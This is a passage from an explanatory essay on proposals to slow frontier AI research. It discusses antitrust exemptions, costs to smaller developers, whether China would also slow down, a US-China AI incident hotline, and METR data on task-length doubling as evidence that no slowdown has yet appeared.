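Safety rules can also cost newcomers a larger share of their budgets. If compliance costs every developer $100 million a year, that equals 0.2% of a $50 billion compute budget but 10% of a $1 billion budget. This fixed cost could drive out smaller companies and reduce the variety of approaches that the case for decentralization depends on.

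However, a limit on speed does not have to favour incumbents. If it applies only at the frontier, smaller developers can keep advancing until they reach the limit, which would narrow the leaders' advantage. Legislators could also exempt small developers from the most expensive requirements, or have the government pay for inspections. The risk of protecting incumbents is therefore a stronger objection to a private agreement written by the leaders than to a public rule that applies only to the most capable models.

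Developers may not need a broad antitrust exemption. Gan points out that under Justice Department guidance, officials judge qualifying joint research and work on common standards by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks it makes sense to treat standards for safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. If Congress itself limited the speed of research, companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with their rivals, which would avoid much of the antitrust problem.

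### Whether China would slow down too

A common argument against slowing down is that China would not. An American law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not Moonshot or DeepSeek. Gan's calculation of the benefits of a common rule covers only labs within one country.

If a leading developer slows down while another country's developers do not, they will overtake it once the delay exceeds its lead. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones range from about three to ten months. That is less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat if they depend on learning from American models or on imported chips, but counting on this would be risky.

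Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. The controls could preserve America's lead and give American companies more time to slow down, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate. Even if both countries feared a catastrophe, China would value an agreement that left it permanently behind less than one between equals.

Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, announced during President Xi Jinping's state visit in September. Xi has also spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI. But in early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for closer cooperation despite progress at the summit.

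A hotline could help a little by giving each government some warning of an incident and some experience of sharing information, which might build trust. But it wouldn't show whether either country had slowed its research. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that each country would need both a quick way to check this and enough confidence that the other wanted the agreement to succeed.

Neither Xi's remarks nor Trump's refusal shows whether China would accept a limit on speed. If both governments believed that the risk was high and that the other would hold back, neither would gain by racing. People who claim that China will never slow down assume that at least one of these conditions cannot be met. There is not enough public evidence to know whether they are right, and refusing to negotiate makes it harder to find out.

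### Whether anything has slowed

There was little sign of a slowdown by early December. METR reported on 20 November that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues also found that their evaluations were getting worse at keeping up with the models' abilities, so slower growth on one test might reflect that test's limits.

Developers have also continued to release models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Amazon's Ergo in December. Anthropic is still releasing stronger models despite its chief executive's call to pace the frontier, although Amodei never promised that the company would stop.

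Release dates are a poor measure of research speed over a few months. Developers had probably done much of the work on these models before the September essay and the accord. A company can also release smaller improvements more often, or slow its most dangerous research while continuing to sell products. The best evidence would be the share of computing power each developer uses to improve capabilities, which embedded evaluators could report if their agreements allowed it.

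OpenAI's pause in August was a real but short slowdown. At the rate of progress METR measured, two weeks without progress would make the tasks a model can complete about 9% shorter than they otherwise would be. That difference would be hard to see among models with different strengths.

Even a large slowdown in September might not have been visible by November. If all developers had halved their rate of progress on 12 September, the doubling time would have risen to 7.2 months, and the tasks would have been only about 20% shorter on 20 November. After a full year, the difference would be much easier to see, because task length would have grown about threefold instead of tenfold.
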